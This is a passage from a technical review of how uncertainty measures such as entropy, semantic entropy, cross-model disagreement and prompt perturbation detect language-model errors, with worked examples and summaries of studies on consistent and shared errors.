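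One study tested four scores on five reasoning models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The scores included entropy and a version of self-certainty restricted to the twenty most likely tokens. Every score was better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right responses from wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, all four were close to chance at telling right responses from wrong ones. Self-certainty did better than entropy for three of the five models. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words, so a response's average score depends partly on how many of these tokens it contains.

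### When an interface returns only text

The measures above need different levels of access to the model. Many interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, often the top twenty. These are usually enough to estimate entropy, and therefore D(p ‖ u). If the missing tokens have a total probability of r, they add at most r × log((V − 20)/r) to the entropy. For a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, this bound is 0.02 nats when r is 0.001 and 0.17 nats when r is 0.01. *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (2025) uses a similar bound and concludes that the error is negligible for its reasoning model.

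Self-certainty cannot be estimated accurately from the top twenty tokens alone. Twenty tokens are about 0.01% of that vocabulary, and self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so the missing ones determine nearly the whole value. The top-twenty version that Zhou and colleagues tested is therefore a different score under the same name. KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions is also hard to compute from the top twenty, because the two models may return different tokens. Models with different vocabularies cannot be compared token by token without some way of aligning the vocabularies.

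If the interface returns only text, the chain-rule estimates and self-certainty cannot be computed, but it is still possible to sample answers, group them by meaning and compare the share of answers in each group. This works for comparing two phrasings or several models, since mutual information needs only the entropy of the pooled shares and the average entropy of each model's shares. However, it requires many answers. Detecting the difference in the Australian example with reasonable reliability takes about 52 answers to a single question. A score can still rank questions better than chance without being significant for each one, but with five or ten answers per distribution, much of the score's variation will be noise. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid estimating shares by measuring disagreement between models from the similarity of their texts.

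## Can these measures catch a model that repeats the same wrong answer?

A score based on one model's answers to one prompt cannot detect a repeated wrong answer, because a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital has the same zero dispersion as one that always names Canberra. More samples don't help, because they come from the same answer distribution. A researcher has to change the model or the prompt to expose a consistent error.

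### How common consistent errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had got wrong and drew 15 more answers to each at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if an entailment model classified all the answers as equivalent. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

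Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Values below 0.5 are expected because a self-consistent error scores zero, the lowest possible value, so it can at best tie with a right answer. If 80% of the right answers also score zero, the AUROC is 0.40, since a tie counts as half. The two results slightly above 0.5 presumably reflect scores computed from different samples.

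A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can answer the question correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. In 10% to 40% of the resulting errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

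These percentages are not an overall rate of consistent errors, since the prompts were chosen because they cause mistakes, the study excludes questions the model never knew, and an answer can pass the threshold without appearing in every sample. But the errors were not random. For Mistral on trivia questions, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

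Confident errors can be very common on difficult questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 students, who each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. In 77% of the runs on GPQA, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, chose the same option at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer this consistently in every run. But each question had only about 2.5 runs on average, and some of the answer keys appear to be mistaken. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of the questions tested.

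### Comparing a model with other models

Hamidieh and colleagues address the problem by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Let r and r′ be two answers from the model under examination, q an answer from another model, and s the cosine similarity of two answers. They define

- aleatoric uncertainty: AU = 1 − average of s(r, r′),
- total uncertainty: TU = 1 − average of s(r, q),
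- epistemic uncertainty: EU = TU − AU.

AU is the degree score. TU is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers.

Suppose model A always answers "Sydney", model B always answers "Canberra", and the two answers have a similarity of 0.60. AU is zero for both models. Comparing A with B gives a TU of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and an EU of 0.40. (The mutual information between the two models would be log 2 however similar the answers were.) Comparing B with A gives the same values, so the score shows that the models disagree but not which one is wrong.

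With more models, the score works like a vote. If four models always name Canberra and a fifth always names Sydney, the fifth has a TU of 0.40 and each of the others has 0.10. If four named Sydney and one named Canberra, the only correct model would look the least reliable.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, choosing models from different companies worked better than the more complex ways the team tried to get a varied set. They computed TU from two answers by each of the five models and AU from ten answers by one model, so both measures used ten answers. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

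The table shows the AUROC for each task, averaged over the five models:

| Task | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, combining several facts | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16, German to English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum, summarisation | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-Open, search queries | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
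| AmbigQA, partly ambiguous questions | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER, questions about scientific papers | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The translation row averages the five models' separate results, because a summary table in the paper's appendix prints much lower figures that contradict them.

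TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task, but the size of the gain is uncertain on some. Each task had only 100 questions, and the models got 91% to 97% right on CoQA and translation, so each result there depends on three to nine wrong answers. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, where the result is more reliable because each model made 29 to 42 errors. When Hamidieh and colleagues ranked the answers from all tasks and models together, the AUROC was 0.75 for TU and 0.71 for AU.

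In tests of two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The gains were smallest on TruthfulQA, QASPER and GSM8K. Hamidieh and colleagues explain this by the variety of acceptable answers, which makes models look as if they disagree when all of them are right. EU worked best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (correlation 0.72). Another possible reason for the small gain on TruthfulQA is that its questions target popular misconceptions, which several models could have learned from similar texts. On GSM8K, TU was worse than AU for Llama, at 0.63 against 0.73. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on that task, so the others' mistakes probably counted against its correct answers.

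Two further results suggest that the improvement does come from consistent errors. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had significantly higher EU than right ones. On TriviaQA, drawing 20 samples from one model instead of 5 raised the average AUROC of AU only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. These AUROCs come from a separate experiment, in which two answers per model gave 0.87 instead of the 0.82 in the table, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

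Much of the remaining weakness may come from the comparison function. Hamidieh and colleagues used Sentence-T5 embeddings, and Hoche and colleagues found that a Sentence-T5 encoder gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91. With that similarity, the Sydney model's TU would be 0.09 instead of 0.40. Different models may also phrase the same answer differently, which raises TU even when they agree. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with an entailment model on TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 for TU and stayed at 0.77 for AU.

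### What the epistemic term measures

EU is not a true distance between two models' answer distributions. The table below shows the exact values that unlimited sampling would give, with a similarity of 1 for identical answers and 0.60 for Canberra and Sydney.

| Model under examination | Other model | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Always Canberra | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
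| Canberra 50%, Sydney 50% | Always Canberra | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | Always Canberra | 0.192 | 0.160 | −0.032 |
| Always Canberra | Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

In the third row, EU is zero although the distributions differ. In the fourth, it is negative because the model's answers are closer to the other model's answers than to one another. The last two rows compare the same two distributions in opposite directions. Their EU values add up to 0.128, which is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance that is never negative.

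Hamidieh and colleagues state in one place that EU is zero only when the distributions match, but their formal proof also requires the two mean embeddings to have equal length. With cosine similarity, both models must therefore have the same dispersion, and in the third row they don't.

None of this matters much for consistent errors. If a model always gives the same answer, AU is zero and EU is the average dissimilarity between that answer and the other models' answers. This average can't be negative, and it is zero only if the encoder treats all of the other models' answers as identical to the model's own.

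A second problem appears when there are few samples. The formula for AU averages over all n² pairs, including each answer paired with itself, so its expected value is only (n − 1)/n of the true dispersion. With two answers per model, as in the main experiments, half of the dispersion is on average missing from AU and counted in EU instead. If two models have the same answer distribution and name Canberra 60% of the time, the true EU is zero, but the estimate averages 0.096 with two answers each and 0.019 with ten. Leaving out the self-pairs would remove the bias. Here too, the problem does not affect models that always repeat the same wrong answer, because their answers have no dispersion.

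TU avoids both problems if the comparison includes only other models, because AU cancels out when it is added to EU. The claim that TU predicts errors therefore doesn't depend on how TU is divided into AU and EU. However, the experiments seem to include the model being tested as one of the five in the comparison set. In that case, the model's own dispersion has a weight of one fifth in TU, and the fully consistent Sydney model in the vote of five would score 0.32 instead of 0.40.

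### Measuring another model's surprise

If the other model's token probabilities are available, it doesn't have to generate any answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and compute how improbable it finds each token. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)),

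where q is the second model's probability and T is the number of tokens in the answer y.

This score is closely related to KL divergence. If the first model's distribution is P and the second's is Q, the average of −log Q over answers drawn from P equals the entropy of P plus D(P ‖ Q). A model that always produces the same text has zero entropy, so the second model's total surprisal on that text equals the KL divergence. If the first model always writes "Sydney" and the second gives that answer a probability of 0.1, the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. If the answer is one token long, CMP is 10.

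On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. It did better in 12 of 15 model pairs. The improvement was largest when Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 7B's answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. AUROC on MMLU did not increase with the accuracy gap between the models, so the second model didn't have to be much more accurate than the first.

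CMP is less reliable on other tasks. When Qwen2.5 7B scored Llama 3 8B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting text, CMP reached 0.77, while Llama's own perplexity reached 0.89. A second model can assign a low probability to a correct answer because it lacks the relevant fact or would phrase the answer differently.

Tan and colleagues tested consistent errors most directly. They trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's hidden states, then added a second classifier that used the hidden states of another model reading the same answer. Adding the second classifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method needs answers already marked right or wrong, and part of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, a classifier using only Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states reached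 0.87, against 0.83 for one using only Qwen's. Someone with access to a stronger model could instead ask it the question directly.

### Errors that models share

Comparing models' answers cannot catch an error if all the models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. As models improve, disagreement between them may therefore become a weaker sign of error.

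Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap was lower partly because Tan's questions had no list of options, so two models could be wrong in many different ways. Llama 70B is also larger and may have answered many of the questions correctly. The 9.6% probably underestimates the overlap between models of equal ability, and the 60% overestimates it for open-ended questions.

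Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activations and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If two models each accepted 20% of false claims, they would both accept 9.8% of false claims at the first correlation, 8.2% at the second, and 4% if their errors were independent. The measured shares were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, but a different method of reading the activations gave a slightly higher share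 between families than within them. Reducing error rates can matter as much as using more varied models.

Models in even a very large collection can all fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems and 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without answer options. They did not necessarily all give the same wrong answer, and if their wrong answers differed, TU would be high and correctly signal a problem.

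When nearly all models agree on a "wrong" answer, the test may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of these, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Counts of shared errors are therefore somewhat too high, although most official answers were sound.

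### Changing the prompt

A researcher with access to only one model can vary the question instead. *SPUQ* (2024), short for Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification, changes both the prompt and the temperature. According to Wang and Zhang, the prompt changes include rewording the question, inserting dummy tokens and rewriting the system message, which contains the model's general instructions. One version measures how well the original answer agrees with the answers to the altered prompts. Another has the model state its confidence each time and averages the stated values.

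If a model always answers "Sydney" to one phrasing of a question and "Canberra" to another, its dispersion is zero for each phrasing, but comparing answers across phrasings reveals the conflict. This comparison should detect many of the errors Simhi and colleagues found, because the models answered the same questions correctly under a plain prompt. It can't detect an error that the model repeats under every rewording. Some of Ding's examples seem to be of this kind, since several students using different prompts got the same confident wrong answer.

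Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical argument for changing the prompt. They represent the correct answer as a numerical function f of the question and the model as an approximation g. Rewording should leave f unchanged, so any change in g is a sign of error. For small random changes of size σ that don't affect f,

Var(g) / σ² ≈ ‖∇g‖² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients of f and g, the directions in which each function increases fastest. The variance shows whether the model responds to the same features of the question as the correct function does. It doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. If g were always f + 5, every answer would be wrong, but the gradients would be parallel and the variance would be zero.

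Their score, Inv-Entropy, works as follows:

1. Reword the question several times and collect an answer to each version.
2. Compute the similarities between the questions and, separately, between the answers. Divide each row of the two matrices by its sum to obtain matrices Pₓ for the questions and Pᵧ for the answers.
3. Multiply the matrices and compute −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of PᵧPₓ.
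4. Repeat with different sampled answers to each version and average the results.

Each row of the product shows which versions of the question are likely to go with a given answer, which is why the name includes "inverse". Suppose five versions of the Australian question all have a similarity of 0.90 to one another. The score is log 5, or 1.609, if every answer is "Sydney". It is 1.613 if three answers name Canberra and two name Sydney, with a similarity of 0.60 between the cities, and 1.659 if all five answers are completely dissimilar. The score rises only slightly with disagreement in this example, and a model that always names Sydney gets the same score as one that always names Canberra.

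Song and colleagues report that Inv-Entropy outperformed existing measures of semantic uncertainty in tests that included GPT-3.5-Turbo on five question sets. In those tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TriviaQA, compared with the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues reported for trivia with a different model.

Some questions allow a stricter check. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so we can detect an error without knowing which claim is true. When two models' text answers both accepted a false claim, both models also accepted its opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test. The check missed the remaining errors because at least one of the models had rejected the true claim and so didn't contradict itself.

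### Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge

Different answers to different phrasings don't always mean the model is wrong, because the phrasings may differ in meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide uncertainty into two parts. A language model writes several clarifications of the user's question. The model being tested then answers each clarification several times, and an encoder turns the answers into embeddings.

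The method computes the von Neumann entropy, the formula used in Kernel Language Entropy, from the similarity matrix of all the answers. It does the same for the answers to each clarification separately. The total then splits exactly:

entropy of all answers = average entropy within clarifications + variation between clarifications.

The question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. Suppose a model always answers "The New York Yankees" to the team clarification and "Yogi Berra" to the player clarification. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.60, the eigenvalues of the combined matrix are 0.8 and 0.2, so the total entropy is 0.50. The entropy within each clarification is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the question.

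Walha and colleagues call the variation between clarifications aleatoric and the entropy within them epistemic. Hamidieh and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the spread of answers to a fixed prompt, which is close to what Walha and colleagues call epistemic. A consistent error therefore has opposite effects on the two papers' "epistemic" scores. If a model answers Sydney for every clarification of the question about Australia's capital, Walha and colleagues' score is zero, while Hamidieh and colleagues' is high as long as the other models answer Canberra.

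The spectral method is therefore more useful for identifying ambiguous questions than for exposing consistent errors. Walha and colleagues report that it detected ambiguity better than earlier methods, and that its total uncertainty better predicted whether answers were correct.

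## What do these measures show that accuracy does not?

Two models can have the same accuracy but behave differently when someone repeats a question. Suppose model A always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on six questions out of ten. For each question, model B gives the right answer in 60% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in the other 40%.

| | Model A | Model B |
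|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy of one answer | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two answers to a question differ | 0 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer, 5 samples | 60% | 68% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer, 101 samples | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC of dispersion | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Majority voting can correct nearly all of model B's errors but none of model A's. A single test result is also less reliable for model B. Model A gets six right every time it takes the ten-question test, while model B gets exactly six right about a quarter of the time and four or fewer 17% of the time.

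Dispersion shows this difference but doesn't predict errors for either model. It is zero on every question for model A and constant across questions for model B, so it can't rank right answers above wrong ones. Confidence is measured for each answer, and it does separate right answers from wrong ones for model B, because each right answer agrees with 60% of the samples and each wrong one with only 40%.

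### Different verdicts on the same case

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found a similar contrast between commercial models. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognise it. The tested models then had to say which party should win. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the question worded identically each time and the temperature set to zero.

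| Model | Questions with conflicting verdicts | Verdicts that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude and GPT-4o differed by only one percentage point in accuracy, but GPT-4o contradicted itself on four times as many questions. Accuracy near 50% is unsurprising for cases that divided the judges. These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

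Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured stability as the share of answers that gave the most common verdict. If a model favours one party 14 times out of 20, its stability is 70%. With only two possible verdicts, this share ranks questions in the same order as entropy or average disagreement would. The table counts a question as unstable even if only one verdict out of 20 differed. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just below 100%, so GPT-4o was not evenly split on all of the 43% of questions counted as unstable.

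A legal expert reviewed pairs of analyses in which the same model reached opposite conclusions. None was unsound; they weighed the arguments differently. Cosine similarity between two such analyses would probably be high despite their opposite conclusions, because they discuss the same facts and legal rules. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme avoided this problem by asking the model for its verdict in a second message and comparing only the verdicts.

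Instability also gives different information from case difficulty. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were independent. But the correlations between the models' stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, so most of the instability was specific to individual models.

### Changed probabilities behind an unchanged answer

The probability a model gives an answer can change even when the answer stays the same. *Confidence Without Cause* includes a problem about the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The problem also gives the floor area of the laboratory, which doesn't affect the answer. Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct answer, 36 J, for all four floor areas tested. However, the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with the largest area than with the smallest, so its probability fell by almost two thirds.

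The study has 155 sets of four such prompts, and a computer algebra program checked that the varying detail could not affect the answer. A set counts as sensitive if the correct answer's log-probability falls by at least 0.5 nats relative to the first prompt, a loss of about 40% of its probability. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 sets and Llama 3.1 8B on 32, and both were sensitive on 25 of the same sets. Qwen was sensitive more often when the irrelevant quantity had the same units as the answer (53% of sets) than with other irrelevant quantities (34%).

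These counts include sets in which the model's answer was wrong or changed, so they don't show how often probabilities shift while the answer stays correct. Some of the largest drops also have little practical meaning. In one problem, the correct torque is 6.928 N·m. Mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 N·m lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 10 nats, but that answer already had a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰ under the first prompt.

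Jensen-Shannon divergence would be near zero for a change between two negligible probabilities, but larger for a change that affects what users see. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, and the same wrong answer has the remaining probability in both cases. The correct answer is still the most likely, so a model that always chooses the most likely answer remains accurate. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.119 nats, and a user who samples one answer now gets the wrong one 45% of the time instead of 5%. *Confidence Without Cause* reports no values for its own Jensen-Shannon measure.

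Sampling repeatedly from one version of the prompt is a poor substitute for comparing versions. In the same study, agreement among sampled answers predicted which sets were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A model can answer each version consistently and still change its answer between versions because of the irrelevant detail.

### Matching the spread of human answers

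For some tasks, variation is part of the correct result. If five people label the emotion in a sarcastic comment, three may choose amusement and two annoyance. A model meant to reproduce human judgements should then give both labels, in about those proportions. Accuracy against the majority label rewards the opposite behaviour:

| Model's answers | Expected accuracy | Entropy, bits | Jensen-Shannon divergence from the people, bits |
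|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.236 |
| Amusement 60%, annoyance 40% | 60% | 0.97 | 0 |
| Amusement 40%, annoyance 60% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.029 |

The first model has perfect accuracy but the worst divergence. Entropy can't distinguish the second model from the third, because it measures how much the answers vary without comparing them with a target. Average cosine similarity has the same limitation. Neither high nor low dispersion is good in itself here. The same is true when the target comes from a rule instead of people, as when a user asks a model to simulate a fair coin.

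*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Four language models each labelled every comment 40 times, ten at each of four temperatures. The fifth model in the table is a smaller classifier trained on the same collection of comments.

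| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people, bits | Correlation between model and human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| Trained classifier | 0.299 | 0.47 |

The maximum divergence is 1 bit, so all four language models were far from the human distributions. Their answers also varied only slightly more on comments that divided people than on other comments. The classifier did better in both respects, although it may have seen some of the test comments in training.

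A large divergence can reflect a model choosing different labels from people, rather than failing to reproduce their disagreement. On comments where everyone chose the same emotion, the language models' divergence was still between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the classifier, so much of the gap came from choosing different labels in clear cases. GPT, Claude and Llama, for example, chose "disapproval" too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points. The correlation between entropies is better evidence about disagreement because it doesn't depend on which labels the model chose.

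Small groups of annotators also add noise. If people in general split evenly between two emotions, four of them will split evenly only three times in eight. A model that reproduced the even split would still have an average divergence of 0.06 bits from the labels of four people. This is far too small to explain the results above, but it would be larger if more than two emotions were plausible.

A low divergence can be misleading too. Qwen had the lowest divergence of the four language models partly because it often answered "neutral", which avoided large errors. Inoshita and colleagues reduced the divergence of the other three by 12% to 14% by adjusting each emotion's frequency to match human labels, but the same adjustment slightly increased Qwen's divergence.

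A model's uncertainty may track how much people disagree on a question even when its answers don't match theirs. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested ten small Llama and Mistral models on 2,998 questions from American opinion surveys. It compared the entropy of each model's probabilities for the answer options with the entropy of the survey responses, and the correlation was at least 0.5 for every model. But the models' top answers matched the public's only 27% to 43% of the time, against about 27% by chance, and their ranking of the options was close to random.

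Part of that correlation may come from the number of options. For both models and people, the maximum entropy is 0.69 nats on a question with two options and 1.61 nats on a question with five. A model that always spread its probability evenly over the options would therefore show some correlation with human disagreement without understanding any of the questions.

Moore and colleagues also used Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, to test whether uncertainty tracks correctness on MMLU. They split the questions into certain and uncertain ones, then compared how often the model chose A, B, C and D with how often each letter was correct. This comparison can miss every error. Suppose A and B are each correct on half the questions, and the model always picks the wrong one of the two. Every answer is wrong, but the distance is zero. Measuring accuracy would require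 comparing the model's choices with the correct answer on each question.

### Where a chain of reasoning settles on an answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Accuracy judges only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a chain that settled on that answer early from one that was undecided until near the end. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used KL divergence and cosine similarity together to find the sentences that decide the outcome:

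1. Restart the model just before a sentence 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence there and continues to a final answer.
2. Restart it just after the original sentence 100 times.
3. From the first batch, keep only the continuations whose new sentence has a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original. The others are too similar to show what would happen without it.
4. Compute the KL divergence of the first batch's final answers from the second batch's.

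Suppose the first batch answers "19 bits" 30% of the time and "20 bits" 70% of the time, and the second batch answers "19 bits" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.03 nats, so the sentence has a large effect. If a later sentence raises the share of "19 bits" from 90% to 95%, the divergence is only 0.02 nats. Two batches of 100 answers from identical distributions would differ by about 0.01 nats on average, so the later sentence's effect is barely distinguishable from noise.

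Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning first pointed towards 20, which is wrong, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of success rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

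Across the 20 chains, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The cosine filter may exaggerate this difference. Two calculations that differ in a single number can have a similarity above 0.8, and the filter then discards continuations in which the calculation went differently. Calculations changed the answer most under the older method, which doesn't use the filter but also measures something different. If a sentence rules out an answer completely, the KL divergence also depends on how the researcher smooths the zero count.

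Bogdan and colleagues excluded from their analysis all sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed on an answer. They treated the answer as settled at that point, although it could still be wrong.

Sampling noise can look like a change in the model's answer distribution. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied this with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They restarted one model at every token and the other at every sentence, sampling 200 continuations for each likely next token. With this many samples, the answer distribution was nearly flat along most of the chain, with sudden jumps at a few points, whereas with only 20 samples it fluctuated throughout.

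They measured change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when an answer has a count of zero. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, two batches of 20 samples differ by 0.13 on average by chance, and two batches of 100 by 0.06. Bigelow and colleagues confirmed that this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as the calculation assumes.

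Because most of the chain is flat, neighbouring positions can share their samples. Bigelow and colleagues' method first looks for jumps, then averages the answers between them. When they restarted the model at every fourth token, 30 samples per position with averaging were about as accurate as 99 without it. Restarting less often saves more computation but can miss a jump. Near jumps, the error rose from 0.07 with a restart every four tokens to 0.16 with one every sixteen. Averaging gave no benefit at the largest jumps.

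Token entropy is easier to compute, but it can flag places where the answer is already settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from a reasoning chain of about 67,000 characters that ends in the correct answer. A method that uses Jensen-Shannon divergence placed all ten of its suggested turning points in the first 26% of the chain, where the model repeatedly made and repaired errors in a calculation. Token entropy placed six of its ten in the final part, where all the sampled continuations already led to the correct answer and only the wording was still uncertain. This single example doesn't show how often the two methods disagree.

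### Confidence that tracks consistency

Sampling would be unnecessary if a model could report its own chance of being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict this chance before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine or arithmetic. The target was the probability the original model gave the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to this probability (correlation 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the trained confidence came from a linear readout of the model's internal state instead of a written statement.

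Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or merely consistency, which they define for M options as

consistency = 1 − H / log M.

Consistency is the KL divergence of the model's answer distribution from the uniform distribution, divided by its maximum possible value. A model that splits its answers 60% to 40% between two of four options has a consistency of 0.51. A model that always chooses the same option has a consistency of 1, even if that option is wrong.

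For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was often high on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency there too. Across all the test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

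On unfamiliar topics, the trained models mostly learned to estimate how much their answers would vary across samples, without drawing those samples. This estimate is useful because consistent answers are more often right, but it misses errors that a model makes consistently. The tests covered only small models that answered without reasoning first.

A different training target may help with some of these errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state confidence using scores from a classifier that reads hidden states, instead of the models' measured accuracy. On three unfamiliar sets of factual questions, this improved stated confidence mainly on questions the models never answered correctly. A model can fail such a question by repeating one wrong answer or giving different ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the method catches consistent errors.

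## How well do they predict errors on different tasks?

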